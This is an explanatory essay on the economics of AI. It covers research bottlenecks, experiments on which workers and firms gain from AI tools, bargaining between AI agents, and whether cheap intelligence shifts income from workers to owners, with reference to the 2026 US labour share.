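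Amodei, who used to be a biologist, is more optimistic about medicine. He thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that many of them needed ingenuity more than equipment. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

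He also thinks better drugs would shorten their own trials. Many trials are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number they need falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Intelligence can get around a limit this way, but it helps less with finding rare side effects, which takes many patients, or with testing drugs against ageing, whose benefits may take decades to appear.

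Amodei and Jones could both be right. By Jones's formula, a tenfold acceleration at θ = −1 is possible if the tasks that AI can't improve account for less than about 32 percent of spending, or less than 10 percent if money can't speed those tasks up. Amodei imagines an AI that goes beyond a better AlphaFold and does nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants. So they disagree mostly about how much of biology an AI could take over, and how soon.

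Rapid progress in a few fields might also do little for the economy as a whole. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. If half the economy became a thousand times as productive and the other half only 20 percent more productive, the harmonic average would be just 2.4 times its original level.

### Can intelligence remove the bottlenecks?

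Jones's ceilings apply to a fixed list of tasks that machines can't do. People who expect more from a superintelligence can reply that it would shorten the list. It could design robots to run experiments day and night, simulate a chemical reaction instead of carrying it out, or invent a method that makes a whole stage of research unnecessary.

The model can account for all of this. A robot that takes over an experiment, or a simulation that replaces one, raises the share of tasks that machines perform. A stage that researchers can skip is equivalent to a task that a machine does instantly and for free. At θ = −1, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the ceiling, provided the machines are good enough at everything else.

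But Jones's model can't be used to predict how quickly that share would fall, because he sets it separately from how capable the machines are. For a superintelligence, the connection between the two may be the most important question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this connection in a model of AI research, where better technology both lets a given amount of computing power do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. An AI that only became cheaper to run would soon reach one of Jones's ceilings, while one that also learned new tasks would keep raising the ceiling.

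New tools can also create work for people. Jones cites a comment on his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers had transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still did a large share of the important ones. I expect this to matter less with an AI that can also learn the new tasks, though it might still be unable to do those that need hands or legal permission.

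Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, ask the same question about the whole economy. They divide it into physical work and work that people could do entirely on a computer. If the two are complements, adding AI while physical output stays fixed helps less and less, an effect they call intelligence saturation. Better teaching materials can improve a school only so much without good teachers and classrooms. But if computer-based products can replace physical ones, as a video call can replace a flight, output can keep growing as AI is added, even though physical production doesn't grow.

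They assume that the two kinds of work are complements and base their estimate of how strongly on figures for labour and capital in manufacturing. That is a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether it would hold for an AI that was looking for substitutes. They also cite the Swedish study of top earners as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish, but this is weak support because Finland and Norway show the opposite pattern.

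AI research should be one of the easiest fields to free from bottlenecks, since it happens almost entirely on computers. Its main scarce input besides thinking is the computing power needed to test ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI could get around this limit, because better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that experiments and training require.

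Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with thinking, using data on four companies from 2014 to 2024. When pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee. This suggests that companies can easily substitute staff and computing power for each other, so a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

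Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The leading models had grown so much that an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. On this measure the estimate was about zero, meaning that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They don't know which of the two answers is right, so the strength of the bottleneck is unsettled even in the field that AI companies know best.

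In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up AI research. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. That figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it could reach 15 percent soon.

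Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of AI research much more than others, which could cause growth spurts that later stall. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, making one of them a thousand times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by only about half. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other process too.

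They also point out that an acceleration could be narrow. A system can keep improving AI just by getting better at finding algorithms, which it can test on a computer. It could therefore become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while hospitals were still waiting for drug trial results.

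## When people use AI, who gains most?

If everyone had the same AI and it did much of the thinking, the gaps in what people achieve should shrink if they come mostly from differences in cognitive ability, but stay large if they come mostly from circumstances. Economists have tested this by giving some people an AI tool and comparing their results with those of similar people who didn't have it.

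### Doing one job

One of the first large studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave them a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that read each customer chat and suggested replies the agent could edit or ignore. Some agents got the tool earlier than others, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved 30 percent more, while the best became only slightly faster and their conversations got slightly worse.

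Suppose a weak agent resolves two issues an hour and a top agent three. A 30 percent gain for the weak agent alone would cut the top agent's lead from 50 percent to about 15 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think weaker agents learned the best agents' habits from the tool, since they began to write more like stronger agents. Agents kept some of their gain during software outages, when they still worked faster than they had before they got the tool.

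Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an online experiment from early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers and consultants. Each did two short writing tasks, and half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second. Those who could use it took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. Their first grades also predicted their second grades less well, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT.

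Most of the people who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and those who edited longer didn't get better grades. The gap between good and bad writers therefore shrank mainly because ChatGPT did the writing for both.

Both studies compared people with fairly similar jobs or education. Employers had already turned away many of the people who would have done worst. To compare a wider range of people, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults without going through employers for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). Some had completed less than half of a degree, if any, and the rest had completed more than half. Each had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by working out what was wrong with a business and proposing a solution.

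Cruces and colleagues found that, without AI, better-educated people scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less educated people. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. Both groups improved, but the less educated gained 1.24 standard deviations and the better educated 0.83. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.20 standard deviations below better-educated people who had used it. Heavy use of the assistant produced good answers even from people who put in little effort, but only those who had also worked at the problem did much better afterwards.

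The economist Alex Imas keeps a running review of this research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* As of March 2026, most studies, but not all, had found that less skilled or less experienced workers gained most. Studies of software developers, for example, disagree. Cruces and colleagues cite three company experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks and the less experienced gained more. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers that found the gains concentrated among experienced developers, with little sign of any benefit for those early in their careers.

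### Running a business

Unlike customer support agents, business owners have to find their own customers and pay for their own computers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyans with small businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. A random half got an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The others got business training guides, which people rarely use.

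On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the AI, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. In the 2024 draft, the loss among weak businesses was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain among strong ones was less certain.

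Strong and weak owners asked similar questions, about as often, and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and weak owners tended to pick generic ones. About 51 percent of weak owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 39 percent of those without it. Strong owners more often chose something that suited their own business, such as another power source during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise as a complement to AI access.

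Expertise is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from circumstances. Otis and colleagues counted owners as strong if they had high revenues and profits, which depend on location, savings and regular customers as well as judgement. An owner with savings can buy a generator when the AI suggests one, while an owner without savings may have little to try except lower prices. The researchers also followed sales for only about two months, and a discount might take longer to win loyal customers.

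Judgement about where to use AI can be taught, at least to some people. In an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, Kim, Kim and Koning (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026) showed a random group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Every startup also got AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, so the groups differed only in what they learned about using AI (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). The startups that saw the examples found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They didn't want more staff, and they wanted about 40 percent less outside investment.

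The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. These gains come from comparing the top tenth of each group at the end, and a startup could have reached the top tenth after starting with little or no revenue. One startup went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks without hiring technical staff. So unlike the Kenyan study, this result doesn't show whether the startups that began ahead pulled further ahead.

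AI also seems to help some people start a business with less money. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese company registrations and found a surge in new firms after ChatGPT's release in places where more people already had AI skills. Small firms accounted for all of the increase, which was strongest among first-time entrepreneurs and in businesses that needed little outside finance.

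### Replacing a skill or multiplying it

These results are more consistent than they first appear. When an AI can produce the finished work, anyone who uses it can reach roughly the AI's level. People who were far below that level gain a lot, while people who were already above it gain little or even do worse by following its suggestions. Customer support and short writing tasks are close to this case.

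Advice from an AI can improve a business owner's skill, but the owner also needs other things, such as capital. Suppose a company's value is the founder's skill multiplied by the founder's capital. Ruth has a skill of 10 and 10 units of capital, while Tom has a skill of 5 and 1 unit of capital, so her company is worth 100 and his is worth 5. An AI then raises both founders to a skill of 12. Tom now matches Ruth in skill, but her company is worth 120 and his is worth 12. Inequality has fallen if it is measured by the ratio between the two values, which dropped from 20 to 10, but it has risen if it is measured by the difference, which grew from 95 to 108.

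Unlike Tom's lack of capital, poor judgement about advice is not a circumstance. In the Kenyan study, the AI gave owners ideas but not the ability to tell which were good, so more ideas could do harm. This is partly a limit of the models of the time, since GPT-4 had only the information about a business that its owner typed. A newer model that could read the accounts and track the stock might choose better than the owner, and weak owners would then have the most to gain. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, a registered trial of a customised business adviser in Kampala, has not yet reported results. No adviser can provide a better location or a bank loan, though it might help an owner apply for a loan.

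### Does a better model give its user an edge?

Most of these experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't. Soon almost everyone may have one, and then we will need to know how much it helps to have a better one than other people have.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Using AI raised the average grade for their work from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 percent, or two minutes of a 25-minute task. But people with newer models didn't produce better work than people with older ones, even though the newer models did produce better work when run without a person. Merali suggests that people stop once the result seems good enough, although in this experiment a grade of 5 doubled their pay.

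A model one year newer therefore gave people working with a chatbot only a modest advantage. Merali's participants had mainly text chat with few tools, so the results may understate what newer agents can do. The advantage could also be larger when the AI works on its own.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of that situation in a small market at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

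This is the closest to a direct test of capability under equal circumstances, because the same people offered the same goods with the same budgets each time.

| Having Opus instead of Haiku | Difference | Could it easily be chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | No |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | No |
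| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | Borderline |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | Yes |

The average price was about $20, so people with the better model gained roughly 12 or 13 percent per deal. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Anthropic notes that its estimates of the price effects may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

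In the run that counted, people made 186 deals, so the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, having Opus instead of Haiku would be worth about $14 in better prices. Starting with $200 instead of $100 would have been worth more than having the better model. Nobody started with more than $100, though, so the experiment can't show how capability and wealth would have worked together.

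People with Haiku don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did. That difference could easily be chance, but some people may still have noticed a little, because in a sample this small at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Nobody lost anything in practice, because Anthropic used a run with only Opus agents for the real exchange of goods.

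People understandably miss a gap of this size, because a seller who gets $18 for an old lamp doesn't see the $20 that another agent would have got. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them when they use it themselves. Imas describes a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

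### When the bargaining position matters more than the bargainer

In larger simulations, stronger agents also usually get better deals, but the size of their advantage depends on whether they are buying or selling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and houses. With a weak model selling, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with the same weak model buying, changing the seller's model moved it by as much as 14.9 points. This may be partly because the sellers knew the wholesale price and the buyers didn't. If so, an agent benefits more from its intelligence when it also has better information.

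Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models reached deals that captured more of the possible gains. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the strongest never did. But a better model doesn't always win its owner a larger share of the gains. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got a slightly larger share, whereas Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models.

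Patience mattered most. In a classic theory of bargaining by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes the deal worth less to them. If both reason perfectly, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂),

where d₁ is the fraction of the value that this side keeps after a round of delay and d₂ is the fraction that the other side keeps. Suppose a buyer makes the first offer and both sides lose 5 percent per round. The buyer then gets 51 percent and the seller 49. If the seller is in a hurry and loses 10 percent per round, the buyer gets 69 percent and the seller 31. Neither side has made a mistake, so better reasoning within the negotiation wouldn't help the seller. A cleverer seller would have to change the situation, for example by finding a second buyer or hiding the hurry.

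Liang and Xu told their agents how patient each side was, and patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation they could explain in the division. Capability, the buyer's private information and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10 percent. As with wealth and test scores, these shares depend on how much each factor varied, and the researchers chose how much patience varied. They also point out that an owner can tell an agent to act more patient than the owner is. Doing so carries little risk for a company with plenty of cash, but a seller who needs rent money by Friday may lose the sale.

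*Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes this development as a shift from contests between people to contests between their agents. In such a contest, one side's gain from a better agent is partly the other side's loss, and the gain may vanish when the other side gets the same agent. Faster customer support is different because one worker can improve without making another slower.

### From tasks to careers, firms and wealth

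A worker who gets more done in an hour doesn't necessarily earn more. Imas summarises a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys on AI use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. In companies that provided chatbots and training, 19 percent of workers said they were saving more than an hour a day.

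Some of that hour probably went to tasks that AI didn't speed up, such as meetings. The employer might also have kept the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, and they note that a company whose new workers become more productive may hire more of them or look for an AI that replaces them. The same result could also be bad for experienced workers, because if a tool lets newcomers work as well after two months as they used to after six, the extra four months of experience are worth less to an employer.

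The experiments also do not show who will use AI most when nobody assigns it. According to Imas, use is concentrated among better-paid office workers, and one survey found that managers used it almost twice as much as front-line staff. If the least skilled workers rarely use AI, it can widen the pay gap even if it helps them most when they do.

Careers also depend on what people learn. The support agents and the less educated Argentines kept some of their improvement without AI. But in an experiment Imas describes, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming tool, and those who had AI help scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't. The engineers who had help would presumably manage well while they had AI, but they might find it harder to notice its mistakes.

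A short experiment on firms can't show what happens once their competitors learn the same methods. A startup that doubles its revenue may have found new customers or taken customers from another startup. If it took another startup's customers, teaching every startup to use AI the same way would raise total revenue by much less than the experiment suggests.

None of these studies measured wealth, which builds up over decades, so even small advantages can matter a great deal. Suppose a better agent saves a household 5 percent on $10,000 of purchases a year, and the household invests the savings at a 5 percent return. After thirty years, it would have about $33,000. A household that spent ten times as much would have about $330,000 from the same agent.

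## Who collects the gains if intelligence becomes cheap?

A household that saves money by using a good AI agent keeps those savings only if nobody raises prices in response. The company that runs the agent may charge more for it, or a landlord may raise the rent after noticing that tenants have more to spend. When one input to production becomes plentiful, its price falls. The money people used to spend on it then goes to customers, through lower prices, or to the owners of inputs that are still scarce.

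### A town with ten taxis

Suppose a town licenses only ten taxis, and each takes $300 a day in fares. The car costs $100 a day, the driver earns $150 and the licence owner keeps the remaining $50. Then an AI that drives as well as a person goes on sale for $10 a day. The town still allows only ten taxis, which carry as many passengers as before, so fares don't fall. Each licence owner now keeps $190 a day instead of $50, though the owners didn't invent the AI.

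If the town drops its limit but the AI needs a special chip, and there are only enough chips for ten cars, the $190 goes to the chips' owners because everyone who wants to run a taxi bids for the chips. If neither licences nor chips are scarce, new taxis keep arriving until a day of driving brings in only enough to cover its $110 cost, and passengers get the $190.

| | Day's fares | Car | Driver or AI | Licence owner | Chip owner |
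| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers, ten licences | $300 | $100 | $150 | $50 | – |
| AI drivers, ten licences | $300 | $100 | $10 | $190 | $0 |
| AI drivers, ten chips | $300 | $100 | $10 | $0 | $190 |
| AI drivers, no shortage | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 | $0 |

The AI drives equally well in all three cases, so its ability doesn't determine who gets the $190.

In a whole economy, many inputs could play the same role as the licence. Chips, data centres and electricity are in short supply now, but high prices encourage companies to supply more, so the owners may profit greatly for some years and then lose their advantage. Governments can end a shortage of legal permissions at any time, though existing holders will usually lobby against it. A hospital's patient records or a bank's reputation would be harder for a rival to reproduce, even with very capable AI.

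Land is scarce only in some places. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that only about 5 percent of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources.

Human work could also stay scarce. If patients still want a human nurse when AI does nearly everything else, nurses' pay should rise, because patients will have more money left to spend on nursing.

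### How easily can machines replace workers?

Whether owners or workers gain most from cheap AI depends on how easily capital, meaning everything productive apart from people's work, such as buildings, machines and software, can replace labour. Trammell and Patel explain the usual case, in which it can't easily do so, with a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis earns more. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, water gets so cheap that they earn less in total than at the start, and everyone who buys water gains. Extra hammers likewise lose their value when there are no workers to use them, whereas robots that could use the hammers themselves would stay valuable however many there were.

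Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, companies use about σ percent more capital per worker. In the standard model, where σ never changes,

capital income / labour income = A × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where A is a constant. Suppose workers start with 60 percent of income and owners with 40 percent, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold with no other change in technology.

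| σ | Workers' share of income | Wages | Owners' total income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.7 times as high | Falls by 97% |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 13% | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |
| Unlimited | 1.5% | Unchanged | 100 times as high |

At 0.5, the owners are like the people who dug too many oases. At 2, workers' share of income collapses but their wages still more than quadruple, so a falling share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Wages stop rising only when machines can replace people completely. They could fall if the machines also became cheaper, since few employers would pay someone $30 an hour for work that a robot did equally well for $5.

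Past evidence mostly supports a low σ. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found consistently that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would be strange if labour were not the bottleneck. However, the economist Brent Neiman and his co-author inferred from international data that companies were replacing workers with machines. Workers' share of income had fallen in countries as different as Germany, Japan, China and India, and the fall was generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheaper fastest.

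Both kinds of evidence come from machines that needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel accept that capital and labour have complemented each other until now, but expect advanced AI and robots to end this. If they are right, estimates from an economy that relied on such machines are a poor guide to σ in an automated one, just as evidence from research teams is a poor guide to how an infinitely good machine would affect science. But if people remain necessary for even a few things that everybody wants, workers' share of income could rise.

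### Why existing wealth could matter more than talent

People with talent but no money have usually become rich by selling their work or starting a company. Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI could make both impossible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the reasoning. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. Everyone also gets about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone earns the same return. All fortunes grow, perhaps spectacularly, but the ranking from richest to poorest stays the same.

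Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow. They revive the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to increase from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the returns on capital, but would be right about an economy that no longer needed workers.

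Suppose two families with no talent for business each own $1 million and earn 10 percent a year on it. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 percent a year. After fifty years, the first family has about $74 million and the second about $11 million, while a family that started with nothing still has nothing.

Many families would start with almost nothing. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and about 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports that the top tenth of American households own nearly three quarters of the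 country's wealth and the bottom half own 2 percent.

If nearly all income came from shares, incomes would be about as unequal as share ownership is now. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Owning a home would help less than people might expect, because an ordinary house isn't used to make chips, robots or energy.

Poor countries have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones, because they could import equipment and techniques that made their workers far more productive. As Trammell and Patel recount, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that poor countries lose this advantage when machines can easily replace workers. A country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

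These predictions hold only if machines do nearly all valuable work (including physical work), governments redistribute little, and rich families keep their fortunes. Heirs have often spent their inheritances, but Trammell and Patel expect more families to put their money into trusts that prevent this.

### Falling returns, competition and cheap goods

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, says it is hard to separate the parts of Trammell and Patel's argument, which include how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment loses value (depreciation) and who really pays taxes on capital. Depreciation matters because owners can spend only what is left after they replace old equipment. If servers worth $100 million earn $35 million in a year but lose $30 million in value because newer chips make them obsolete, the owner is only $5 million better off. Rapid technical progress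 could therefore raise owners' share of income before depreciation much more than their share after it.

Competition can pass the gains to customers, as it did for the passengers when there was no shortage of licences or chips. In a November 2026 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that continued competition among AI companies could make the technology "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", while concentration would send the gains to the owners of a few winning companies (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). He also said that competition had kept access relatively broad so far (IANS, *US*, 2026).

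History suggests large firms may collect the gains first, even if others get them later. The economist Gregory Daco made this point to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. In the 1990s, a handful of technology companies made the early investments and profits, but cheaper software soon raised productivity across the economy, and wages followed. AI may take longer to spread because it needs much more equipment.

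Cheap goods would help people even if their share of income fell. Suppose a household spends $16,000 a year on rent and $24,000 on things that AI then makes 80 percent cheaper. If the rent stays the same, the household can buy everything it bought before for $20,800 instead of $40,000. It is much better off if it keeps its income, but if it loses its only wage, it still has to find $20,800, most of it for rent.

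Governments could also tax the owners and share out the money. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. But companies could move their capital abroad more easily if a factory could run anywhere without skilled workers. When a tax drives a factory abroad today, its workers may lose more than its owners do. If the factory had no workers, none of the burden would fall on them, but the country would still lose the revenue when the factory left.

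Today's owners may not hold the assets that gain value. If robots make factories cheap to build and permits to use river water for cooling become scarce, factory owners lose and permit holders gain. A large, varied portfolio protects its owner against such changes better than a single house does. The changes might therefore alter who is rich without doing much for people who own nothing.

### American workers' share of income in 2026

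The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is the usual measure of how workers and owners divide what an economy produces. In the United States it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the labour share's peak at 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960. Roytburg reports that corporate profit margins reached a record in the second quarter of 2026.

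Another measure counts only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of the whole economy's income. That share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which put 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

These numbers are easy to misread. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, who worked on tax policy under President Biden, gives a simple formula:

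change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity.

If pay and prices both rise by 3 percent and productivity rises by 2 percent, the labour share falls from 53 percent to about 52 percent. Workers can buy as much as before but receive none of the extra output. Anything that holds back pay or raises productivity has this effect, whether or not it involves AI.

### Why AI may not be the cause

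Most of the fall in the labour share happened before companies had much AI to use. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explain that the share stayed around 63 percent for much of the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. It has fallen another 1.6 percentage points since just before the pandemic, but they found it was following much the same path as in earlier recoveries. They also found that the fall happened within industries rather than through a shift towards industries that employ few people.

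This second finding isn't evidence against AI as a cause, because AI could also reduce workers' share within an industry. It also covers only 2019 to 2024, so it can't show what newer AI agents have done. The timing of the decline is better evidence against AI as the cause. Haver Analytics, using a measure that excludes some taxes, puts the fall at about 8 points between 2000 and 2022 and says the further fall people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". Daco likewise attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. GDN Online attributes much of the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing jobs abroad.

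Part of the fall in the labour share reflects how people classify their income. A dentist who owns her practice can take the same money as salary or as profit, and since 1986 American tax law has often made profit the better choice. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to changes in the legal form of businesses. Bernstein accepts this, but thinks the rest reflects a real loss of bargaining power.

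Only part of the income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners. Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* points out that the usual figures count tariffs and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment as income from capital. After removing depreciation and taxes, it finds labour's share within its historical range. AI chips lose their value quickly, so heavy spending on data centres could lower labour's share as usually measured, even if the owners had not yet gained much.

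ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026) makes a weaker argument. It notes that companies kept most of their extra profits for reinvestment, and that dividends and interest payments grew 52 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while household and government income grew 72 percent. But the profits a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, who can benefit through a higher share price.

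Figures on jobs are also ambiguous. American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, according to Yam News. The cuts attributed to AI were more than twice the number for all of 2025, but October accounted for only 1,265 of them. Employers may prefer to blame AI when the real reason is weak sales. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which job advertisements fell more in occupations that AI could affect. The fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and its timing matched the rise in interest rates more closely.

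Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would provide more convincing evidence. If each company's labour share fell soon after it adopted AI, and the fall remained after removing depreciation, AI would be a likely cause. AI could have an effect even if the national labour share stayed stable, because workers' losses in some industries could offset gains in others.

### Who owns the AI companies and the computers?

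Many fast-growing AI companies are private for their first years. They belong mostly to founders, early employees and large investors, and ordinary savers can usually invest in them only indirectly, for instance by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They expect it to keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value secret technology and a company may not want to reveal it. AI could also counter this trend by helping small investors judge private companies or pool their money.

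Computing power is concentrated too. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country and is adding to it quickly. According to trade figures that Roytburg cites, its net imports of large computers, a category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion by summer 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. Few poor countries could spend even a hundredth of that.

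A country can host data centres without owning them. American companies are building some in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, which Trammell and Patel attribute to the region's oil, not its workers. If a foreign company owns the data centre, the host country can sell it electricity and tax it, but most of the profit may go abroad. This already happens with natural resources in countries such as South Africa, where foreigners own about half of them.

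### If nobody needs people's work

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people who debate the economics of AI often rely on key assumptions without stating or even noticing them. One is that governments will keep protecting ordinary people's property, votes and benefits when they no longer need those people's work.

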